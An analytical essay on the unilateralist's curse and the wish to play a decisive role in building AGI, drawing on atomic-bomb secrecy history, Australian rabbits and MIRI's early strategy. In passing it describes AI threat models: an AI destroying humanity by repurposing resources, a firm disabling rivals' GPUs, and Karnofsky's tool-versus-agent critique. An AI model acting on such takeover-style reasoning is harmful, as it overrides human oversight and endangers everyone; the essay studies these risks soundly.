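# The wish for a decisive role in AI, and the risk of acting alone

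## Why well-meaning people act alone too often, and what a wish to be decisive adds

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it. Some of their founders had warned that it could end in catastrophe, but they reasoned that someone would build AGI sooner or later, and that it had better be them or a small group they trusted. Some physicists had reasoned much the same way about the atomic bomb.

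If a dangerous technology is coming, it matters who handles it, and some people are more careful than others. A person who concludes that they or their group should handle it may therefore have sound reasons. But the conclusion is also flattering, and people can reach it because they wish for a decisive role. They want to be the ones who settle the outcome, which is different from wanting the outcome itself, and few admit to this motive.

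Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, described a motive very close to the wish to be decisive in an April 2026 blog post, written after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. He compared the contest over AGI to the ring of power in Tolkien's novels, which corrupts most of those who touch it. As PC Gamer reported, the ring in his comparison was "the totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'", rather than AGI itself. Altman was not a neutral observer. In the same post, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*, he took pride in having refused Elon Musk "unilateral control" over OpenAI, and he was about to face Musk in a trial in which Musk sought his removal. The post is therefore poor evidence about which people at the top of the field have this motive, though it is good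 evidence that they recognise it.

In this field, a lab is a company or institute that builds the most capable AI models. The labs are racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a goal that has at times had legal force as well as glamour. For years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI reached AGI, as Willison recounted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). The contract clause that set this condition appeared to end in April 2026.

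People use the word "singleton" in two senses. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced it for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" that can fend off any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. As Bostrom (2005) describes it in *What is a Singleton?*, either a democratic world government or a dictatorship would qualify. Founders of AI companies came to use the word for a single development effort with no effective rival. A *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, posted on the forum LessWrong, describes how Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the lab DeepMind, hoped to gather the best AI developers into one team. People in the industry still discuss the idea of a single dominant firm. According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, Altman told OpenAI's staff in October 2026 about three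 proposals that people in the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one of them, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", meaning the chips on which labs train and run their models.

### The wish, and a question that tests for it

Of the rival explanations, money is the easiest to distinguish from the wish for a decisive role. Someone who wants to get rich from AGI will give up the deciding role at some price and be content with shares in a company that someone else runs. The desire for power for its own sake is broader. Someone who loves command will accept it in a city council or a football club, and would want control of AGI even if AGI were harmless. The wish for a decisive role concerns one momentous question, and generous people can have it too. A person may want AGI to cure diseases and fully intend to hand over control afterwards, but still need to have been the one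 who did it.

A reasoned belief that one is best placed to act is hard to tell from the wish to be decisive, since both can lead to the same speeches and decisions for a long time. Unlike the wish, the belief rests on facts about the people who might act, such as their skill, caution and resources, and should change when those facts change.

In each case, we can ask whether the person would accept the same result from someone else. Consider a researcher who has worked for ten years on a vaccine and learns that another team has one that works just as well and will reach patients sooner. A researcher who wanted only the vaccine would be relieved, one who wanted the money would ask about licensing, and one who wanted to be the person who ended the disease would start looking for faults in the other team's trial. Most people would probably feel some of all three, so what they do next is a better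 test than what they feel.

The weak point of this question is the phrase "the same result". Someone who turns a rival away can reply that the rival's result would not be the same. With AGI that reply is often reasonable, because nobody can easily enforce a rival's promise to be careful. A refusal therefore proves little by itself. It is stronger evidence of a wish for the decisive role if the person said in advance what a rival would have to do, the rival did it, and the person then added a new condition. Offering to help a competitor, or being willing to join a project without having the final say, is evidence against such a wish. A "yes, of course" from someone who has no serious rival yet is almost no evidence at all.

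### Rabbits in Australia

Even people who care only about the common good will act alone too often, for reasons Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explained in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The unilateralist's curse arises when any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone, whatever the others think of it. Each person judges the step on its merits, with some error. Whether the step is taken therefore depends on the most optimistic person's judgment. If that person badly overrates a harmful step, it will happen even if everyone else sees the harm and holds back.

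Their plainest example of harm is the rabbit in Australia. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy settler in Victoria, had his family in England send him rabbits to hunt on his estate. Plenty of other people could have done the same. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm and might provide a touch of home". A ship carrying 24 of them reached Melbourne on Christmas Day, according to *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022), though the National Museum of Australia says he released 13 wild rabbits. Within three years there were thousands. By 1865 Austin had boasted to a local newspaper that he had killed 20,000 on his own land, and by 1906 rabbits had reached the west coast, spreading at about 100 kilometres a year. In the early 1880s one pastoralist reported that they had cut his wool clip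 by 80 per cent, according to a history page at the Australian National University. Rabbits still cost Australian agriculture an estimated $200 million a year.

To find out where these animals came from, Alves and colleagues sequenced the protein-coding DNA of 187 rabbits, including 62 from mainland Australia. Of those 62, 57 belonged to one closely related group that stretched across the continent, and the researchers traced it to Austin's shipment.

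The story is an imperfect example of the curse, though. Bostrom and his co-authors write that there were "virtually no wild rabbits" in Australia before Austin, which seems right. But five domestic rabbits had landed with the first British fleet in 1788, and settlers made at least 90 more importations over the following 70 years, as KVIA, a Texas television station, reported from the same research. Almost all of those rabbits died out or stayed where they were. Alves and colleagues think that Austin's spread because they had wild ancestry and coped better with open country. Anyone who looked at the record in 1859 would have concluded that two dozen more rabbits were harmless, so Austin was not unusually optimistic. There is also no sign that other landowners weighed the danger and held back. In New Zealand, Mark Twain wrote in a passage that *Exotic Intruders* reprints, people had "banqueted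 and lauded" the man who brought in the rabbit, and would have hanged him later if they could have caught him. Austin also wanted the rabbits for sport, which is not a particularly altruistic motive.

In *DNA profiling solves Australian rabbit plague puzzle* (2022), a University of Cambridge release, the study's lead author, Joel Alves, drew a narrower lesson that still holds: one person, or a few, can be enough to do devastating damage to an environment.

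Unlike the rabbits, another of Bostrom and colleagues' examples involves disagreement about whether to act. Until the late 1970s only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided to keep the mechanism secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that this secrecy let a small security elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny. For that public-spirited reason, they worked out the mechanism and published it in 1979, accepting that it might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa develop a bomb of their own. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether publishing it did any harm.

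### The model

The mathematics is short. Let V\* be the true value of the step for the common good, so that a harmful step has a negative V\*. Each of N people forms an estimate, which is V\* plus a random error, and the errors are independent of one another. A person acts when the estimate comes out above zero, which happens when the error is larger than −V\*. Write F for the cumulative distribution function of the errors: F(x) is the chance that an error comes out no larger than x. One person then holds back with probability F(−V\*), and all N hold back with that probability multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one of them wrongly acts is whatever remains:

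P = 1 − F(−V\*)^N

If V\* = −1 and errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the harm is about as large as the typical error in judging it. F(1) is 0.841, so a person alone acts wrongly about 16% of the time. With five people, the chance that all hold back is 0.841^5, or 0.42, so the chance that somebody acts is about 58%. That chance rises to 82% with ten people and 97% with twenty, even though nobody in the larger groups is worse at judging than the person alone.

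The group errs almost entirely by taking steps it shouldn't. If the step is a good one (V\* = +1), the group misses it only when all five people underrate it enough to decide against it, which happens about once in 10,000 times.

Bostrom and colleagues relate this to two older results. In an auction, the winner is the bidder with the highest estimate of the item's value, and so tends to overpay; economists call this the winner's curse. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that, under suitable conditions, the average judgment of a group gets closer to the truth as the group grows. But the highest judgment moves further from it. With five people and the errors above, the highest estimate is on average 1.16 above the true value, so the keenest supporter of a step worth −1 will, on average, value it at +0.16.

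The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. When a plan needs everyone's consent, the most pessimistic person can block it even if it is good, just as any one permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution.

The 58% figure assumes that the five people's errors are independent, but people who read the same essays and talk to the same colleagues make some of the same mistakes. If half of the variance in each person's error is common to all five, the chance that someone acts falls to about 41%. If all five make exactly the same error, the chance is 16%, the same as for one person. Austin's contemporaries were probably close to this last case. The errors of people who think about AGI surely overlap a lot too, though no one has measured how much.

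The model also assumes that everyone wants only the common good, and that errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they argue that good intentions do not protect a group from the curse. Under their remedy, a principle of conformity, each person who could act alone should be less ready to do so. In the notes to an earlier version, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas did consider people who are self-interested or biased toward optimism. A self-interested person can go wrong because private gain conflicts with the common good. An optimistic bias makes a mistaken act more likely even when only one person is able to act, and they call this "unrelated to the curse".

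### The wish as a bias

Although a bias and the unilateralist's curse have unrelated origins, they compound each other when both are present in the same group. A wish to be decisive would be such a bias. The figures that follow are this reference's own calculation, which adds one term to the published formula.

A person with an upward bias of b acts when V\* plus b plus the error is above zero, and so holds back with probability F(−V\* − b). Suppose V\* is still −1 and all five people have a bias of 0.5, half the size of a typical honest error. Each then holds back with probability 0.691, and the chance that somebody acts rises from 58% to about 84%.

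If four of the five people are unbiased and the fifth has a bias of 1, the harmful step looks neutral to the fifth person on average, so that person has a 50% chance of acting. The chance that somebody acts is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.841^4, or about 75%. Replacing the biased person with four unbiased people would leave the group with the same risk. The other members' restraint doesn't offset the risk the biased person adds, because in this situation they have no way to stop anyone. That person would also be hard to identify beforehand, since someone with a bias of 1 still declines half the time.

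These sizes are illustrative. Nobody has measured how strongly a wish to be decisive biases a judgment about AGI, and the bias could be much smaller or much larger than 0.5.

The term b can stand for two different things, and the arithmetic is the same for both. The wish may distort what a person believes, so that someone who would love to be the one to build AGI safely finds the arguments that it can be built safely a little more convincing than they are. Or the person may see the danger quite accurately but count the role itself as a benefit that offsets some of it. More evidence and frank criticism can help with a distorted belief but not with a preference, which involves no factual mistake.

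### Who gets the means to act, and "better me than them"

The model starts with N people who are already able to act and does not explain how they became able. This is a serious omission for AGI, because starting a lab takes years of work and a great deal of other people's money, and someone who thinks the project is a mistake will not begin. Bostrom and colleagues notice the problem when they discuss who should have a vote on a risky step. They point out that some people lack the means to take the step only because they judged it to be bad and never developed them. A poll of those who can act would leave these people out and be biased towards yes.

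The same filter changes the right value of N. Suppose that twenty people were once in a position to start building, that the true value is still −1, and that only those who thought well of the idea went on to acquire the means. An observer who arrives after the others have moved to other jobs may find three people with the means and calculate the risk for a group of three, which is 40%. But those three are the most optimistic of the original twenty, and the chance that at least one of the twenty would be willing to act was 97% from the beginning.

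A wish to be decisive would strengthen the filter, because it gives people a reason to spend those years. So would some ordinary attractions that working for caution mostly lacks. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote in his Cold Takes blog essay *How to make the best of the most important century?* that speeding up a favoured company's or country's AI work is "lucrative, exciting and naturally easy to feel energy for".

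A deeper mismatch between the model and how people in the field talk is that Bostrom and colleagues assume the step has the same value whoever takes it. A person who thinks "better me than them" rejects that assumption. Such a person may agree that AGI built now would do harm, put its value at −1, and expect a careless rival to build it with a value of −3. Going ahead then looks like a gain of 2 compared with the rival's version. The harmful step can happen without anyone misjudging anything, and advice to distrust one's own optimism doesn't help, because the person is not optimistic.

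The argument depends on two things that its users often take for granted: that the rival will really act, and that the person's own effort will replace the rival's. If both go ahead, as when someone starts a new lab and the old ones keep running, the world gets the −3 anyway, possibly sooner because of the competition.

The argument also depends on being right about who is safer, and anyone can make it, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. If five people each believe they are the safest, at least four of them are wrong. Karnofsky's essay gives reasons to expect that sort of mistake. He contrasts a "competition" frame, where the main concern is who gets transformative AI first, with a "caution" frame, where it is that nobody builds it hastily. He thinks people default to the competition frame because a contest between good and bad sides stirs them more than an impersonal risk of sloppy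 design, and because they tend to be overconfident about which side is good. In a later post on Cold Takes, he imagines trying to explain both the power and the dangers of AI to a friend, who grasps the power first and runs off to make sure the right people build it.

The model assumes that the value of an act does not depend on who performs it. A person who would accept the same result from someone else fits that assumption. A person who would not is also weighing something else, which may be a well-founded judgment of the rival or may be the wish for a decisive role, and the formula does not distinguish between them. Karnofsky put serious weight on both the competition frame and the caution frame, and allowed that someone concerned mainly with caution might still want one country far enough ahead to take its time.

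## Physicists who acted alone on the atomic bomb

In early 1939 a handful of physics laboratories could each publish measurements that helped show whether an atomic bomb was possible, even if the others objected. This is close to the situation in which the unilateralist's curse arises. Many of the physicists kept their letters and cables, so historians know fairly well what they believed at the time and whom they consulted.

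### Szilard's pact and Joliot-Curie's refusal

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, openly wanted to save the world. In memoirs excerpted by Amerikai Magyar Szó (1979), a Hungarian-American newspaper, he traced this "predilection" to his mother's tales. In 1932, in Berlin, he read *The World Set Free*, a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities and a world government follows. Szilard recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968) that an acquaintance named Otto Mandl told him that same year that mankind could escape its recurring wars only by trying to leave the earth, which would satisfy its need for heroism. Szilard replied that if he came to agree and wanted to help save mankind, he would probably go into nuclear physics, because only atomic energy could get people off the planet. Richard Rhodes, in *Chapter 1 Moonshine*, the opening of a history of the bomb, thought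 Szilard's ambition to save the world went deeper than his commitment to science.

In September 1933 Szilard realised that an element which gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. He applied for a patent the following spring and later assigned it to the British Admiralty, without payment, to keep it secret. British colleagues still suspected him of wanting money, according to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 article based on the physicists' own papers. By 1935 Szilard was proposing "something like a conspiracy of the scientists", who would share dangerous results only with nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries.

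Few people took this seriously until chemists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938. They found that neutrons could split uranium, and whether a bomb was possible now depended largely on how many new neutrons each split released. Szilard, by then unemployed in New York, asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that a 10 per cent chance of dying is not remote.

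On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the French work on fission. He warned of bombs, but said he was writing to explain a cable that he might send later. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris about uranium, and did not mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot-Curie and his collaborators, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea of secrecy. In mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

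Two teams at Columbia, including Szilard's, had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, wanted the journal to hold the papers back. Fermi disagreed but said the majority should decide, and arranged for the delay. When the French note appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published how many neutrons came out, which was the number that mattered.

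He and his friends then tried to organise everyone at once. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, a friend of Halban's, cabled Paris to propose that physicists send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had found what first, but that the journals delay printing them. Two prominent British physicists promised support, as did a group in Washington that was working on fission. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who was visiting the United States, agreed to go along, though he doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion and doubted even more that anyone could keep it secret.

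The French replied around 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable" but came too late. They then said they would publish. Weart gives several reasons, based on team members' later recollections. Joliot-Curie believed in the open exchange of science. He found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as he could tell, two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were promoting. If others broke it, they would get the credit, and his team might not get the money it needed to develop nuclear power. He also thought a bomb was many years away at best, which was true of the kind physicists then had in mind, made from a huge mass of natural uranium.

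Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the project, attributed the French refusal to a letter that the *Physical Review* had printed before all the Americans had joined. In Weart's account, the French were reacting to a news release that wrongly implied the Washington group had already announced their discovery. That group had actually seen a harmless side effect of fission.

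On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Germany then began official research on uranium. In Britain the paper led George Thomson to warn his government, and it may also have helped start Soviet research.

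A secrecy pact could work only if every laboratory kept to it, so Joliot-Curie's decision to publish settled the matter for all of them. He had consulted his own team at length. His reasons included a wish for credit, though he seems to have wanted to be first with a discovery rather than to decide what became of the bomb.

Weart calls the outcome a disastrous failure for Szilard. The effect of the refusal is harder to judge. The discovery of fission was already public, and German physicists might have written to their ministries a few months later without help from Paris. Germany never came close to building a bomb, but fear of a German bomb drove the Allied project. Albert Einstein, who had signed Szilard's warning to President Roosevelt in August 1939, later said he would "never have lifted a finger" had he known the Germans would fail. The Federation of American Scientists, which atomic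 scientists founded after the war, quoted that remark in a 1994 review of the choices they had faced.

### Breit's committee

Szilard gave way in April 1939, when the head of Columbia's physics department ruled in favour of publishing, but he did not always defer so readily. By February 1940, the committee that Roosevelt had set up in response to Einstein's letter was doing almost nothing. Although Szilard was the foremost advocate of secrecy, he tried to make the government act by threatening to publish a paper showing that a reactor made of uranium and graphite would probably work. Einstein let the White House know that the paper would appear in print unless somebody held it up. The threat was partly a bluff, since Szilard had already asked the *Physical Review* to delay the paper.

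Two more results that spring were at least as sensitive. Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbs hardly any. This made graphite a cheap moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that a chain reaction can keep going. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, but agreed once the head of department asked. In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new fissionable element, now called plutonium. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publication, partly by implying that an official effort to withhold papers was under way, although none existed yet.

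Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin who had discussed the problem at length with Szilard, argued for censorship at a meeting of the National Research Council and became chairman of a subcommittee on uranium. Smyth dates the meeting to April 1940, and Weart to about the beginning of June. In the American Institute of Physics' *Gregory Breit* (1975), a telephone interview, Breit recalled giving the subcommittee a name that referred to isotopes to avoid the word uranium.

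Breit then wrote to the journal editors on his own initiative, proposing that authors send papers on fission to his committee before publication. The committee would circulate the sensitive ones to a few researchers. The papers would eventually be published with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit, which dealt with the loss of credit that had worried the French a year earlier. The war also helped. As France was falling, Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley wrote to Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months before. Within a few weeks the scheme covered all American research on fission, with no government involvement. The journal printed the papers it had withheld in 1946, according to APS News (2024).

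Breit's initiative differed from Joliot-Curie's in that any editor or author could have refused to take part. The case that it did good is also stronger than most. Late in 1940 German physicists measured carbon's absorption, got it wrong and gave up on graphite. They turned to heavy water but never had enough of it. Weart thinks that publication of the American figure might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war. Still, the graphite figure and Turner's prediction were already being withheld before the committee began work, so the committee deserves only some of the credit. The secrecy was also incomplete. In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published their production of neptunium, the first step toward plutonium, because they had not seen its connection to fission.

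According to JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, Igor Golovin, deputy to the head of the Soviet programme, said that the Americans' silence helped convince Soviet physicists that a bomb was under way. The National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council announced the voluntary censorship publicly, and TIME reported that the *Physical Review* had so little new material left that it came out once a month instead of twice.

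Szilard had spent five years asking for an arrangement like this one, but Breit left him out of it because, as Breit recalled, some people were prejudiced against him. Weart records no protest from Szilard, which is weak evidence that he wanted the secrecy more than a place in running it. Breit does not seem to have been attached to a decisive role either. During the war he worked on fuses and mines, believing the bomb would come too late for the fighting in Europe, and he thought many of the scientists working on it were looking after their careers.

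### Hall and the American monopoly

Theodore Hall joined the American bomb project at 18, while still a student at Harvard, and reached Los Alamos, a remote laboratory in New Mexico, in January 1944. Demis Hassabis would later picture a similarly secluded team of scientists building AGI. By that summer the German army was in retreat. The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal* says Hall came to fear that the bomb's real target would be the Soviet Union, and that the United States would have a monopoly on it after the war.

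Hall discussed this only with his college friend Saville Sax. In October 1944 Hall went to New York, supposedly to celebrate his nineteenth birthday, and he and Sax each found a Soviet agent. Sax then served as courier while Hall handed over what he knew about implosion, the use of ordinary explosives to squeeze plutonium until it detonates.

Accounts of Hall's reasons differ. In 1997 he said he had felt strongly that an American monopoly was dangerous and that countries should share atomic information, according to the Nuclear Museum. But Spartacus Educational's *Theodore Hall* quotes a report by Sergei Kurnakov, Hall's Soviet contact, in which Hall says that no country except the Soviet Union "could be entrusted with such a terrible thing". In that report Hall favors one side rather than a balance of power, though Kurnakov had reason to send Moscow the more loyal version. Hall's widow,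 Joan, mentioned both motives in a television interview described by the Washington Examiner, saying that he thought the Soviet Union was a good society and feared that the United States might become a very reactionary power.

Many others at Los Alamos could have done what Hall did. One scientist there told the FBI that Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who was also spying for Moscow, was perhaps the only one in the group to act on a theory that "almost all of them" accepted. Four decades later, the scientist Martin Deutsch clarified that remark for the Federation of American Scientists: most people had thought the Russians should be told that the bomb existed, a much smaller step than sending them its design. Hall and Fuchs did not know about each other. If nearly everyone shared the fear and only a few thought it justified espionage, those few made the decision for the rest.

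The federation estimates that the Western scientists who spied for Stalin sped up the Soviet bomb by about two years in total. According to The Nation, Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel, who wrote a book about Hall, estimate that Hall and Fuchs together saved two to five years. Hall's information filled important gaps in what Fuchs had sent and, as a second source, made it more believable. Nobody has worked out how much later the Soviet bomb would have come if Fuchs had spied but Hall had not.

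Whether the world was better off is even more disputed. The Nation argues that American planners in the late 1940s were seriously preparing a pre-emptive attack on the Soviet Union, and that the early Soviet bomb stopped them. According to ScheerPost's *The Un-Oppenheimer* (2024), David Lindorff's book *Spy for No Country* makes a similar case and credits Hall and Fuchs with the birth of mutually assured destruction. The federation was more doubtful. It found that people in Washington really did talk about preventive war, but the West did not start one during its years of advantage, and the Los Alamos physicist Robert Serber said that people with these fears "did not understand America".

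Hall had also expected, as The Nation concedes, that a nuclear stand-off would lead to a ban on the weapons. It led to an arms race instead, and espionage contributed to that race. President Truman ordered an all-out programme to build the hydrogen bomb a few weeks after Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) says that the revelations definitely influenced the order. A favourable verdict on Hall depends on the claim that the Soviet bomb prevented a war, and no one can show that the war would otherwise have happened.

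Little is known about whether Hall wanted a decisive role. He got no glory from what he did, and The Moscow Times reported that when the American government released the evidence half a century later, he would neither confirm nor deny it. His secrecy rules out fame as a motive, but he could still have wanted the private satisfaction of having changed history.

Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, passed uranium samples to the Soviet Union from Canada. May said he stopped meeting Soviet agents after the war because governments were now releasing information officially and international control looked possible. By that account, he gave up the role once he thought others might bring about the same result. Hall, by contrast, went on passing information after the war, this time about the hydrogen bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum. However, May gave his explanation in a confession, so he had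 reason to make his motives sound principled.

### Bohr and Rotblat

Bohr shared much of Hall's fear. When he arrived at Los Alamos in 1943, after escaping from occupied Denmark, he apparently told its director, Robert Oppenheimer, that the bomb would make wars impossible to win. He took his worry to leaders who had the authority to act on it, meeting Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August. He urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the project before anyone used the bomb, while the allies might still agree on how to control it.

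Churchill was hostile. Roosevelt seemed sympathetic, but in September they agreed to keep the secret and make sure Bohr was not leaking it. The FBI watched him, according to The Nation. Pavel Sudoplatov, a former Soviet spymaster, claimed in the 1990s that Bohr had helped Moscow. The Federation of American Scientists investigated and found the charge "wholly unsubstantiated".

Bohr may well have wished to matter, since lobbying both Roosevelt and Churchill in one summer took a good deal of confidence in his own importance. But he left the decision to them and did not go around them when they said no. As a result, his idea of an official approach to Stalin was never tried. Stalin already knew about the bomb from his spies, so he would have learned less from such an approach than Bohr supposed. It might still have been valuable as an offer, though nobody can say how Stalin would have answered.

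Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, left the project in late 1944. He had heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The federation says he resigned because Germany was not going to get a bomb, and the project had been justified by the fear that it would. The Nation says he quit over the exclusion of the Soviet Union. He may have had both reasons.

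Rotblat is usually described as the only scientist who left the project on grounds of conscience. His departure barely affected the work. He withdrew only his own labour and everyone else could carry on, so he could not have imposed a mistake on them. Leaving might have had more effect if the project had not forbidden him to tell his colleagues why he was going. British intelligence had concluded in the summer of 1943 that there would be no German bomb, but Groves, told of this, said he didn't believe it. Most of the scientists at Los Alamos never had the chance to weigh that evidence and decide whether to follow Rotblat.

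### *The Progressive* and the hydrogen bomb

Edward Teller, who had sided with Szilard on secrecy in 1939, spent the following decade pressing for a hydrogen bomb against the wishes of many colleagues. He refused to sign a patent application that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had already signed, saying "I am the inventor of the hydrogen bomb!" This remark shows the wish for a decisive role more plainly than any other by these physicists, though the source is a review by the Federation of American Scientists that is openly hostile to Teller. Herbert York, a physicist who had run Teller's laboratory, told the federation that without someone so determined, the bomb's mechanism might have gone undiscovered for 50 years. That is hard to believe, because the Soviet government had ordered its scientists to study such a bomb in 1948, two years before Truman committed the United States to building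 one.

*The Progressive* decided to publish this mechanism in 1979. Howard Morland, a journalist, had worked it out from public sources and interviews. The American government learned of the article and in March obtained a court order to stop it, arguing that individually harmless facts can amount to a secret once somebody assembles them. The government dropped the case in September, after a Wisconsin newspaper had printed similar material. The article came out in November, and no higher court ruled on whether the magazine had been entitled to print it.

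Defenders of the article can say that if a journalist could find the mechanism, so could a government that wanted a bomb, and that the newspaper published first, so silence from *The Progressive* would not have kept the secret. Critics can answer that even a rough design saves a weapons programme time, and that a government that received such help would have no reason to admit it. The editors accepted that they might be helping India, Pakistan and South Africa. Of the three, only India has claimed to have tested a hydrogen bomb, in 1998, and no public evidence connects that test to the article. It is no easier to trace the benefit the editors hoped for, which was wider public scrutiny of nuclear policy.

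## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the pivotal act

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, spent its early years preparing to build powerful AI itself, so that a safe version would exist before anyone made an unsafe one. The physicists who acted alone on the bomb mostly had a piece of information to publish, withhold or pass on. MIRI's researchers also made an unusually explicit argument for letting one small group act on everyone's behalf.

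Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, founded the institute in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011). The institute kept the name Singularity Institute until 2013. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) described how people might create a smarter-than-human mind from a "seed AI", a program that would improve itself until it could decide what to do next. He signed the document with the grand title "Navigator", although his plan left the later decisions to the machine.

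Ten years later, the institute's researchers worried much more about what such a machine would decide. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, warned that an AI could wipe people out without hating them, by finding other uses for the resources they live on. They thought a treaty restricting AI would be hard to enforce, because the technology promised great benefits and an edge over competitors. They instead proposed "Friendly AI", meaning AI with benevolent motives that stay the same while it rewrites its own code. They did not want its builders to make its moral values permanent, because an AI given the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

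In February 2011 Karnofsky (2011) interviewed the institute's staff for his charity evaluator, GiveWell. They told him they were laying the groundwork for a project to build a friendly AI, which might one day cost several million dollars a year. They hesitated to publish anything that would help people build AGI in general, since that could work against their mission. Szilard would have sympathised with this caution, but it also left outsiders with little evidence that the group could do what it proposed. Money does not explain much of the staff's motivation, since the whole institute spent about $500,000 a year and Yudkowsky earned about $80,000.

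### Karnofsky's criticism

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. He put the chance of a catastrophe above 90% if the institute built a superintelligence and switched it on, even if it had a formal argument that the machine's goals were friendly and had asked 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people to check that argument. He argued that the theory behind the machine's goals might misstate what its designers valued, or state it correctly and still have terrible consequences that nobody foresaw. The machine's picture of the world might also contain a flaw that appeared only after it had begun to change things.

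Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. His intuition was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. He quoted Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to the forum LessWrong, who noted that cryptographers still make mistakes in their security proofs after decades of practice.

Karnofsky's other main objection was that the institute ignored a safer design, which he called a tool. Google Maps is a tool because it works out which route scores best and shows it to the driver, who decides whether to take it. An agent performs the same calculation and then carries out the best action itself. He thought a highly intelligent tool was possible and could help researchers so much with the safety problem that earlier work on Friendly AI would become irrelevant. He argued that the institute was increasing the danger by encouraging people to think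 about agents.

The distinction has proved less stable than he hoped, because companies took language models that answered questions and gave them the means to act. He had anticipated one version of this, in which people build agents to gain power quickly, and replied that such people would be unlikely to slow down for a theory of friendliness either.

He concluded that donors would probably serve the institute's mission better by not giving it money. He also believed that most of its supporters cared more about the mission than about the organisation, so they might welcome a good argument against the institute. Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not clearly answered, which is more than people defending a role usually concede.

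Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky met in October 2013 with Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, a biophysicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. In the edited transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky says that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem and that he didn't expect this to change, "so our mission: just go do it". Karnofsky thought the problem was far too hard for a team that Yudkowsky had trained himself, and that it needed a whole academic field, as string theory has. Yudkowsky answered that he could not picture everyone learning to build a friendly AI unless somebody had learned to build an ordinary AGI five years earlier.

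Yudkowsky was fairly clear that the work did not necessarily have to be his own or happen "in MIRI's basement". He imagined waking up to learn that the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, had secretly run a friendly-AI project for years and was far ahead of MIRI. He said he would conclude that he had been wrong to think nobody was working on it, and that he wanted to be ready for such news. This is easy to say about an imaginary rival, but he also said in advance that a real one would have to work from the ground up with a level of concern "way, way beyond" anything he saw in AI projects at the time.

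### Heroic responsibility

Yudkowsky also gave the field an ethic that suited this mission. In his fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Harry says "heroic responsibility" means that "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault". In the passage, which appears on LessWrong's *Heroic responsibility* page, he insists that telling a teacher about a problem does not make her responsible for it, and that following the school rules is no excuse.

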